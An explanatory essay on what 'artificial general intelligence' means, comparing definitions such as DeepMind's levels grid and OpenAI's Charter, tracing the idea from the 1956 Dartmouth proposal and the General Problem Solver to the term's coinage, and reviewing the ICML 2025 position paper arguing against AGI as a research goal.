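# Artificial general intelligence: its definitions and its uses as research goal, forecast target and risk concept

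## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a machine that can do many kinds of task, usually at least as well as a person. The term became common in the early 2000s to distinguish computer science's old goal of building such machines from the specialised programs that dominated the field. It has since appeared in company charters, public forecasts and arguments about catastrophe, and people use it to mean different things.

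The opposite of AGI is narrow AI, a system for one task or domain. *Artificial general intelligence*, a short reference entry from the engineering association IEEE, lists translation, protein structure prediction and game playing as typical examples. A program can do one of these well without being able to apply what it has learned to the others. A general system would transfer knowledge between settings and learn new skills without being retrained for each. There is no agreed test for whether a system can do this, so anyone who announces or forecasts AGI has to choose a definition first.

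### Breadth and level

A system's breadth, meaning how many kinds of task it can do, is distinct from its level, meaning how well it does them. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person but does only arithmetic. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) wrote clumsily but would attempt almost anything a user could put into words. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) draws this contrast while reporting the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google that AGI arrived when machines "started to have language". That view follows if breadth alone is enough for AGI, but most definitions also require a certain level.

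The usual way of separating performance from generality comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets one against the other in a grid and places the systems of September 2023 in it, roughly as follows.

| Level of performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
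| Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals of 2023 |
| Competent: at least the median of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | grammar checkers | none |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue | none |
| Superhuman: better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none (this cell is superintelligence) |

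A system's overall rating is the level that it reaches on most tasks, so it may do better on a few. The chatbots of 2023 already wrote short essays at the "competent" level, but their mathematics and their grip on facts held them at "emerging". (The calculator, oddly, goes into a bottom row for things that are not AI at all, whatever its arithmetic.)

The grid treats level as a matter of degree but divides breadth into only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to this and grade breadth as well. Their scale has five steps. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the top one as the entire suite of human cognitive tasks across all domains. The objection seems right. A program that handles all kinds of office documents but no images or speech is much broader than a chess engine and much narrower than a general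 mind, so it fits neither column well.

Popular accounts often use a cruder, single scale that runs from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contains a typical version. Its lowest level is a system that performs "a single narrow function", and according to the paper, most experts would put ChatGPT there, alongside Siri. ChatGPT can write, translate and program, but it falls in the lowest level only because the next one requires both breadth and human-level ability, and the scale has no level for systems that are broad but below human level.

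### Three uses of the idea

Morris and colleagues also observe that people use the term AGI to discuss goals, predictions and risks. As a research goal, AGI has to give a direction, and a loose definition is enough if researchers can tell whether they are getting closer. As a forecast target, it has to be an event with a date, so its definition needs conditions that people who otherwise disagree would check in the same way. As a risk concept, it has to mark a warning level that people can recognise early enough to act on. There is no particular reason to expect one definition to serve all three purposes.

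### Families of definition

Most of the proposals fall into four families.

- Formal measures of an agent leave people out. The best known rates an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones.
- Profiles of human abilities take a list of mental faculties from psychology and compare machine and person on each.
- Work-based definitions ask what share of human work a system could do.
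- Effect-based definitions ignore the machine's abilities and look at how much society changes.

The ability profiles differ mainly in whom they compare machines with. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a machine to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a comparison with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.

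Some definitions span more than one of these families or fit none of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, lists eight definitions in current use. Among them are systems that set and pursue their own goals, systems that automate AI research, and systems that carry out scientific research from hypothesis to experiment. Other definitions focus on learning. Morris and colleagues cite the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who defines an AGI as a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can, whatever it knows at the start.

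Any definition that compares machines with people has to specify which people and which tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot define a theoretical property, because there is no standard set of human tasks, no agreed way to add abilities together and no fixed budget of time or computing power. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the more practical objection that a result on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, which is usually picked by the party that claims AGI. Burnell and colleagues partly address this second objection by calling for tests that developers have not seen and that an independent third party has audited. Such tests make cheating harder, but they don't show that the ten faculties on Burnell and colleagues' list are the right ten, and the researchers themselves call the list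 a starting point.

### The OpenAI Charter

The best-known work-based definition comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its Charter, published in April 2018 (The Next Web, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, 2018), describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

In this definition, "highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person at each step, and "outperform" means that matching humans is not enough. "Most" allows exceptions, but the Charter doesn't say how to count them, and counting by tasks, occupations or wages could give different results. "Economically valuable" favours work that has a price. Morris and colleagues point out that such a measure captures artistic creativity and emotional intelligence only indirectly, through films that sell or executives who succeed. They also ask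 whether "work" includes manual labour, and guess that OpenAI did not intend it to, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

A further ambiguity is whether the systems must do the work or only be able to do it. Morris and colleagues prefer the second reading because law, ethics or public resistance can keep a capable machine out of use for years without changing what it can do.

OpenAI has also varied its wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to AI systems "that are generally smarter than humans", dropping any mention of autonomy or work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that focus less on a future AGI and more on present concerns.

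### Terms that people confuse with AGI

"Human-level AI" is an older name for much the same aim. Other neighbouring terms mean something different.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive work. The gap between it and AGI can be very large. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines an AGI as about as capable as one median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence, by its definition, must outperform whole organisations, such as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A machine at expert level in every field falls in between. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". He and his colleagues always expected machines to go past it, but they kept the two stages distinct.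 Agüera y Arcas complains in the same article that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence, or want to know whether the machine is conscious.

Transformative AI is an effect-based term. Sarma and colleagues trace it to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 used it for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition requires neither generality nor human-level ability, so a few narrow systems could in principle meet it, while an AGI that stayed inside the laboratory would not. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it measurably changes society. The gaps can be long. When American factories took up electricity, the productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. The delay may be shorter for AI, because software spreads much faster than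 wiring and sufficiently capable systems might help with their own deployment.

European Union law and the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, use the term "general-purpose AI". It covers models that do many different tasks, whether or not they reach human level. The chatbots of 2023 were general-purpose AI but, on most definitions, not AGI. Economists use a similar-sounding phrase, "general-purpose technology", for things like electricity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a general-purpose technology must have broad uses, keep improving, spread throughout the economy and lead to further inventions.

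The philosopher John Searle coined the term "strong AI" in 1980 for the thesis that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" (quoted by Morris and colleagues), one that understands and has other mental states. Even if a machine could do every job in the economy, whether it had a mind in this sense would remain an open question. Morris and colleagues set consciousness aside because scientists have no agreed method for detecting it in a machine. Most of the nine definitions they compare concern what a system can do rather than how it does it, so an AGI under those definitions need not have any experiences.

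Some researchers do care how a system works. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should be able to learn far more from much less data, without having to take in the entire internet. A system could meet this requirement without being conscious.

### Uneven ability

A person's abilities tend to go together, at least enough that an adult who can prove theorems can also remember what happened yesterday. The same inference fails for AI systems, whose uneven abilities are often called "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes them as reaching expert level on many hard tasks while failing others that most people find simple. *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence* (O'Toole, 2026) traces the expression to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024, and before him to a 2023 paper,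 co-written by Ethan Mollick, that used the phrase "jagged technological frontier".

Tests of AI systems show uneven abilities. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, it got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Models have improved a good deal since then, but more recent work still finds strengths and weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates several systems' performance on eight groups of abilities. Knowledge of facts, language and social cognition were among the strongest. Planning, reasoning about means and ends, and object permanence (knowing that a thing still exists when it is out of sight) were among the weakest. The better systems scored higher overall, but had broadly the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as the others. Because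 the study compares systems rather than tracking changes over time, it cannot prove that the weaknesses will last. The policy researcher Helen Toner expects them to, and in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) she warns her audience to plan for AI that remains extremely uneven.

A single threshold is hard to apply to a system with uneven abilities, because the result depends on how the scores are combined. A system that outperforms 99% of adults on nine abilities but only 20% on the tenth has an average of about 91. It would easily pass a rule based on the average, and would also pass one that requires the adult median on most abilities, but it would fail one that requires the median on every ability. Published definitions differ in this way. Morris and colleagues require a given level on most tasks, while Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%, which allows no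 gaps. Burnell and colleagues argue that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty lacks the generality of human intelligence. They also expect such a lag to matter in practice, since a system that cannot plan will struggle with any long job however much it knows, but they acknowledge that the empirical work on such links remains to be done.

A stricter rule for calling a system "human-level" makes the first system to satisfy it less like a human. By the time its last weak ability reaches the human median, its other abilities will be far above it, which is why Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start.

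Systems can also matter well before they qualify as AGI. In April 2025 Mollick, quoted by Willison (2025), proposed the name "Jagged AGI" for models that were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that it often took a human expert to find out where they could be trusted. None of this matters much to someone who wants a direction for research, but a forecaster's date will depend on the rule for combining abilities into an overall score. A warning level based on the weakest ability may be reached too late. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before it acquires strong ethical reasoning.

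## Was general intelligence the goal of AI research from the start?

Pei Wang reports in *Artificial General Intelligence — A gentle introduction* (2026) that many AGI researchers see AGI as the original aim of AI under a new name. They added "general" because, in their view, people working on single problems had taken over the older label. Wang has long worked on general-purpose systems himself, so he has a stake in this claim. The record of the 1950s and 1960s partly supports his account, although the founders' first joint statement was less definite than he suggests.

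### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month study by ten people the following summer. Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories signed the request with him. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. The study rested on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The four men wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

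The conjecture is broad, but it implies only that, for each feature of intelligence, someone could build a machine that simulates that feature. Separate machines with one feature each would be enough to confirm the conjecture. A general intelligence would be one machine with all the features, and the conjecture does not mention such a machine.

The proposal's list of seven problems points more clearly towards generality. The problems were:

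- writing programs that make full use of a computer's capacity
- programming a computer to use language
- arranging artificial neurons so that they form concepts
- measuring how much calculation a problem needs
- self-improvement
- forming abstractions from sensory and other data
- the part that randomness plays in creative thinking

None of these is an application like chess or translation. Someone who only wanted a strong chess program would have little reason to study abstraction in general. But McCarthy and colleagues set no target level of ability and no test for reaching it. They hoped for a significant advance on "one or more of these problems" in a summer.

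The four men also attached their own research plans, which varied considerably in ambition. Minsky wanted a machine that would build an abstract model of its surroundings and test solutions in it before acting. McCarthy hoped to devise an artificial language, as concise as English and able to express conjectures, that a machine could use to learn to play games well "and do other tasks". Shannon noted that talk of machine intelligence usually turned to the most advanced activities, such as proving theorems or writing music. He proposed to start with simple brain models in simple environments and work upwards. Rochester asked how a machine could show originality. He next planned a program for "some limited class of problems", and thought it unclear how many years or generations a full solution would take.

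After the summer, McCarthy circulated a list of people interested in the subject. For the purposes of the list, he defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. A program that plays good chess and does nothing else satisfies this definition.

The meeting did little to establish a common aim. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled that most participants came for short periods that did not all overlap, and that "there was no real joint work". Those already working on AI continued with their own approaches. Only two groups had results from running programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had one that learned to play checkers (draughts).

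McCarthy also explained the name. He and Shannon had been editing a volume of papers. Shannon wanted a modest title for it, and McCarthy found many of the papers they received pedestrian. For the summer study he "wanted to nail the flag to the mast". Newell and Simon went on calling their work "complex information processing" for some years. According to McCarthy, researchers eventually accepted that the field's name should express "the long term goal". His testimony is useful, but he gave it late and warned that he was relying on memory. He recalled asking the foundation for $15,000, while the proposal's budget gives $13,500.

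### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon soon developed a program they called the General Problem Solver (GPS), described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958). Their earlier theorem prover had contained methods for logic. In GPS they tried to separate the problem-solving method from the facts about any particular problem, so that they could use one method for many problems.

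The method is called means-ends analysis. The program compares the present situation with the goal and picks out a difference between them. It looks for an action that reduces this kind of difference. If the action is not yet possible, the program sets a smaller goal of creating the conditions for it and applies the same procedure to that goal.

A puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi shows how this works. Three discs of different sizes lie on peg A, the largest at the bottom. The player has to bring them all to peg C, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Peg B is free for use along the way. In outline, the program proceeds like this:

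1. It compares the start with the goal and finds all three discs on the wrong peg. It takes the most difficult difference first, which is the position of the large disc.
2. The action that removes this difference is to move the large disc to C. The other two discs lie on top of it, so the program sets itself the goal of clearing them away. They have to go to B, because C must be empty.
3. The medium disc is the harder of the two, and the small disc blocks it. The program moves the small disc to C and then the medium disc to B.
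4. It returns to the large disc. The small disc is now in the way on C, so the program moves it to B, on top of the medium disc, and then moves the large disc to C.
5. The medium disc is now the most difficult remaining difference. The program moves the small disc to A, the medium disc to C and the small disc to C, which completes the puzzle in seven moves.

The same cycle of comparing and reducing can be applied to problems in algebra or logic if the discs and their moves are replaced with other objects and actions. George Ernst and Newell later reported in *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969) that GPS had worked on eleven kinds of task, a wide range for the 1960s, including symbolic integration and the analysis of simple sentences.

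It did not extend much further, partly because people had to do so much of the work beforehand. They had to list the objects, the permitted actions and the kinds of difference, rank the differences by difficulty, and state which actions affect which differences. In the Tower of Hanoi, the ranking provides most of the solution. A program that ranked the small disc first would put it on C at once and then have to take it off again. Ernst and Newell (1967), in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, asked how to write a problem down for such a program. The notation has to be loose enough to express very different problems, yet strict enough for the program to calculate differences. People seldom have such a description for problems outside puzzles and formal mathematics. It is hard, for example, to list the objects, actions and differences involved in calming an angry neighbour.

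The number of possible solutions was another obstacle. If ten actions are possible at every step and a solution takes twenty steps, there are 10<sup>20</sup> sequences to consider. McCarthy and colleagues had anticipated this in their fourth problem, where they noted that trying every possible answer in turn will solve any problem whose answers a machine can check, but is far too inefficient to be practical. Means-ends analysis avoids most of the search when the differences are a reliable guide to progress, but much less of it when a solution requires moving away from the goal for a while. GPS also learned nothing from one task that helped it with the next. In 1976 Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who disliked the names his colleagues chose, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that "GPS" had come to mean "a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles".

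### Early predictions

The founders were less guarded when they wrote about the future. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value. A different specialised program could have achieved each of these feats. The first computer to beat the reigning world champion in a match, in 1997, was Deep Blue, which IBM had built only to play chess.

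Simon's best-known prediction was about the breadth of work machines could do. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do". The twenty years may have begun earlier than people usually assume, because the book draws on essays he had published around 1960. Simon was also writing about technical capability. He expected people to keep many jobs for economic reasons, because employers would use machines where their advantage over people was greatest.

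Minsky made a similar prediction in his textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967). He expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved "within a generation", with few areas of intellect left beyond the reach of machines. In *Life* magazine in November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as promising something much more startling, a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky later denied having said it, but the prediction in his book is clear enough that there is no need to rely on the magazine.

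Simon's sentence is much closer to a modern definition of AGI than anything in the Dartmouth proposal. It specifies both a breadth (all work) and a level (what a person can do), and it is broader than the OpenAI Charter's definition, which covers only "most economically valuable work".

### The turn to specialised systems

By the early 1970s the predictions were doing the field some harm. Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's AI research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's assessment. In his 1973 report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, Lighthill saw value in automating particular industrial and scientific tasks and in computer models of the nervous system. He identified the work that was supposed to join the two with building robots. Researchers had promised that this work would produce general principles of intelligence,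 but Lighthill judged the results deeply disappointing.

Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion, the same growth in possibilities that hampered GPS. Methods that worked on small problems failed on larger ones unless the programmer supplied detailed knowledge of the subject, and a program full of such knowledge was no longer general. In a televised BBC debate that year, Lighthill defended the proposition that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. McCarthy, who argued against him, thought Lighthill had overlooked the study of problem-solving in its own right, whether or not it helped industry or explained the brain. British funding for AI shrank after the report.

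Many researchers drew a similar conclusion from their own work and began to build knowledge of the subject into their programs. The most successful products of this approach were expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. In a blind trial published in 1979, outside specialists rated its treatments for meningitis at least as highly as those of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems for jobs like working out which parts a customer's computer order required.

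In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), McCarthy considered what MYCIN would do if a doctor told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines. It would recommend only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of cholera long before the course ended. MYCIN had rules about bacteria and drugs but no information about the fact that a patient could die during treatment. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), the written version of a 1971 lecture, McCarthy argued more broadly that AI programs had lacked generality since at least 1958. A small addition to what a program was supposed to do often meant rewriting it from the beginning. He thought the remedy was a general store of common-sense knowledge that any program could use, but he admitted that no one knew how to build it.

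Newell kept to the older aim by designing Soar with his colleagues John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Soar was a single set of mechanisms for memory, learning and problem-solving, and they called it "an architecture for general intelligence" in the title of their 1987 paper. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell argued that psychology had plenty of separate findings and now needed one theory to account for them all, and he offered Soar as his candidate.

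In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nils Nilsson of Stanford wrote that AI had begun with the aim of matching people's general problem-solving ability and had then shifted to programs of narrow competence. He hoped that the field was about to shift back, with general programs using the specialised ones as tools. He made the case again in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), calling for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. He also suggested measuring progress by the share of those jobs that machines could perform. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a compilation of definitions since 1947, quotes the 2005 paper at some length.

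### Original aim or later reading?

McCarthy, Nilsson and Wang all described the field's past in order to change its present, which is a good reason to be careful with their histories. If general intelligence was always the goal, then specialists have strayed from it and AGI researchers are the legitimate successors to the field's founders.

Even so, the claim has support in work published decades before there were AGI conferences to promote. Newell and Simon chose the name General Problem Solver (GPS) in the 1950s. In 1976 they published their lecture for the Turing Award, computing's main prize. It proposed that symbol-processing machines have the means for "general intelligent action", by which they meant intelligence of the same scope as in human action. Lighthill may be the best witness, since he had no wish to flatter the field. He attacked the general-purpose robot because he took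 it to be what AI researchers were promising.

But AI research also included narrow work from the start. Samuel's checkers program was among the few working results available to report at Dartmouth, so Wang's description of problem-specific work as having "co-opted" the name is misleading. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, observed that the field largely advances by "tackling one task after another", crudely at first and then better. He thought that one could organize its history by task, such as game-playing or medical diagnosis. One could also organize it by the functions that any intelligent system needs, such as recognition and ways of representing knowledge. A single program could belong to both histories, as Samuel's does, since it played a board game and was also an early experiment in machine learning.

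People also tend to read AGI into texts about something else. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* begins in 1947, with Alan Turing's remark that his planned computer could do any job of a "human computer", which then meant a clerk who carried out calculations by fixed rules. Turing discussed machines that learn in the same lecture, but in this remark he claimed only that a computer could do any calculation a clerk could.

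On balance, Wang's account is right about the ambition. Several founders hoped for machines with the full range of human intelligence and said so publicly while building much more limited systems. The account is wrong if it implies that the field once had a definite target and then abandoned it. None of the founders said how to recognise success, except perhaps Simon with his "any work", and he offered no way to check it. Researchers could therefore spend their careers on chess or diagnosis and sincerely, perhaps in some cases correctly, regard it as progress towards the general aim.

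### How the field of AGI got its name

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of objects atom by atom. The paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, warned that this technology and advanced AI could set off an arms race that nuclear deterrence would fail to contain.

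Most of the paper concerns self-replicating factories, which could multiply a country's arsenal within days or even hours. Soldiers and engineers have always limited war because they get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse. Gubrud feared that AI could give a government a war machine that needed none of them and that it could order into action "without delay or resistance". He needed a term for AI that could replace human brains in general, so he defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He added that they need not be modelled on the brain or be conscious.

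Gubrud's definition resembles several later ones because it combines a comparison with people, a capacity to learn and a test based on work. But he had no research programme to promote, and he thought machines would probably develop in unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence rather than reach it and stop. AI researchers took no notice of the paper at the time.

Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the other suggestions less. He learned only some years later that Gubrud had already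 used the term.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked that term because of Searle's philosophical use of it, and because its opposite is "weak AI", an odd name for a machine that plays chess as well as Deep Blue. "General" also appealed because it recalled the *g* factor, the common element that psychologists infer from people's scores on different mental tests. Goertzel acknowledges that the name is inexact, since no real system is completely general and nobody has an entirely clear idea of what intelligence is. He also objects to "artificial", because it suggests that such machines must be our tools.

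Accounts differ on when the book came out. Goertzel gives 2005 and Wang 2006, while the publisher, Springer, lists 2007 as the copyright year. The editors had started collecting chapters in 2001 or 2002, so the term was circulating among contributors well before the book was published.

A small research community formed around artificial general intelligence (AGI). About 40 people attended its first workshop in 2006, according to Wang. The community started an annual conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009 because mainstream AI researchers did not yet share its outlook. In the introduction to the workshop's proceedings, Wang and Goertzel answered the objections they heard most often: that general intelligence does not exist, that special-purpose systems would always do better, that existing AI research already covered the subject, that it was too early to start, and that AGI would be dangerous.

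The participants agreed that researchers should study intelligence as a whole, but not on what they were trying to build. Wang sorts their projects by what each takes from human intelligence. Some aim to copy the structure of the brain, others to reproduce human behaviour or to solve practical problems that only people can solve. Designers of cognitive architectures, including the group that continued Newell's Soar, try to reproduce a set of mental functions and make them work together. The most abstract projects, including Wang's own, look for general principles of rational behaviour that a machine could follow without resembling a person. Wang warns that the best way to pursue one of these aims is usually a poor way to pursue the others.

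## Should AI research aim at AGI?

The community that formed around the first AGI workshop in 2006 had little money or standing. In 2010 Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to pursue general intelligence. Legg told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that even then they got "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences". Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million.

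OpenAI followed in December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. Its founding announcement used the older phrase "human-level AI", and it officially adopted the term AGI only in its 2018 Charter. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek, also named AGI as its goal, and in January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would build general intelligence too. Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, quotes the investor Masayoshi Son, who told President Trump at the White House launch of the Stargate data-centre project in January 2025 that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Son added that superintelligence would be the goal after that.

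### What the goal does inside a company

The goal of AGI can be useful to a company long before anyone achieves it, for instance in recruiting. When Zuckerberg explained Meta's new aim to *The Verge*, he said that its products would need general intelligence and that "a lot of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems". He admitted he had no short definition of general intelligence. Salvaggio (2025) points out in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* that students rarely train for a career whose goal they think impossible or undesirable, so the people who end up working on AGI are mostly believers. That is a reason to discount their optimism a little, though they also know more than most outsiders about how the work is going.

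The goal also attracts money that an ordinary business plan could not. In May 2019 Altman told investors that OpenAI had no idea how it would earn revenue. He said the plan was to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to make a return. When people laughed, he said he believed it. Two months later Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

The effect of the AGI goal on the choice of projects is harder to see from outside, but a few cases are public. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score, using the same learning method and settings for each. A company that only wanted high scores could have tuned a separate program for every game. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, two years after the team's robot hand had solved a Rubik's cube. Wojciech Zaremba, who led the team, said on a podcast that he still believed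 in its approach, but that it lacked some components needed for AGI. Robots produce training data slowly, whereas a great deal of text was already available on the internet.

### Leaders who prefer another word

Several people leading this work have since come to dislike the term. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he found it imprecise and burdened by science-fiction associations and hype. He prefers "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", because people define it in so many ways. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, uses the term "advanced machine intelligence" instead because he thinks human intelligence is specialised.

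Meta and Microsoft have both moved to "superintelligence" as an aim, each with its own version of the term. Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" (July 2025) would help individuals pursue their own goals, and he contrasted it with other companies' plans to automate all valuable work. Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He wanted systems that solve particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, within limits that people set, and he rejected the idea of an unbounded, highly autonomous machine.

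Only some of this makes the goal clearer. Amodei's description is more specific than most definitions of AGI, but "superintelligence" is no easier to recognise and implies greater capability. The term "AGI" is also hard to avoid. Salvaggio lists Amodei's Nobel Prize sentence as a definition of AGI, along with Suleyman's proposal that a system should be able to turn $100,000 into $1 million. But Amodei was describing "powerful AI", and Suleyman had devised his test for "artificial capable intelligence", a stage he placed before AGI.

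### Six traps

The fullest argument against AGI as a research goal is *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper by sixteen researchers, presented at ICML 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that make it harder for a field to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each trap worse.

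The illusion of consensus arises when people use the same word and assume they share a goal. Salvaggio, one of the sixteen, cites a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House. During it, the definition of AGI narrowed from doing "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer" to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and finally to systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio remarks that calculators and automated telephone switchboards would meet the last definition.

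Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that vague concepts harm experiments, a problem they call "supercharging bad science." For example, one group of researchers claimed that its model showed signs of imagination because it could link objects to their visual context, although nobody had established that this ability was the same as human imagination. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also complain that the field confuses exploratory research, which looks for patterns, with confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. It is hard to think of a result that would refute the hypothesis that some method brings AGI closer.

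Researchers presume value-neutrality when they treat a choice about what matters as purely technical. The paper's example is "universal intelligence", the formal measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks. It looks neutral because its formula doesn't include human purposes. But calling a system more intelligent usually implies that its abilities are worth having, which the formula doesn't establish.

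In a goal lottery, researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives, regardless of its merits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite OpenAI's definition as an example, since "economically valuable work" suits a company better than it suits science or society. They also cite the race for top scores on popular tests, which earns researchers prestige even when the scores are a poor guide to how a system performs in use.

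Generality debt means putting off decisions in the hope that a general system will take care of them. The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. Altman's 2019 answer to the investors is a very clear example. A more serious one, from Salvaggio, is the argument that heavy energy use is acceptable now because AGI will provide a way to deal with climate change. The paper also identifies eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and notes that most papers do not specify which one they use.

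Finally, normalized exclusion is the habit of leaving affected people and relevant disciplines out of the choice of goals. As Salvaggio observes, trade unions have had little say in AGI, although under most accounts of it, AGI would transform work. The cost of computing power also excludes most universities.

The paper recommends that researchers state specific scientific, engineering and social goals. It also recommends that they pursue many such goals by many methods, with computing resources spread more evenly among them, and that they give users, affected communities, data annotators and experts from other fields a part in setting the goals.

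The paper claims only that AGI aggravates existing problems, and Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the section on bad science also occurs without it. A good test of the claim would compare laboratories or papers that aim at AGI with similar ones that do not. The paper instead offers examples, and some of these count against the claim because they involve problems that arose without AGI. The image-recognition software that labelled Black people as gorillas, which the paper cites as a result of exclusion, was a narrow system. So were the expert systems that companies funded heavily while neural networks were neglected, which the paper cites as a case of a good research programme losing out for bad reasons. The claim is more convincing for the illusion of consensus and for generality debt, because both depend directly on the vagueness of the term "AGI".

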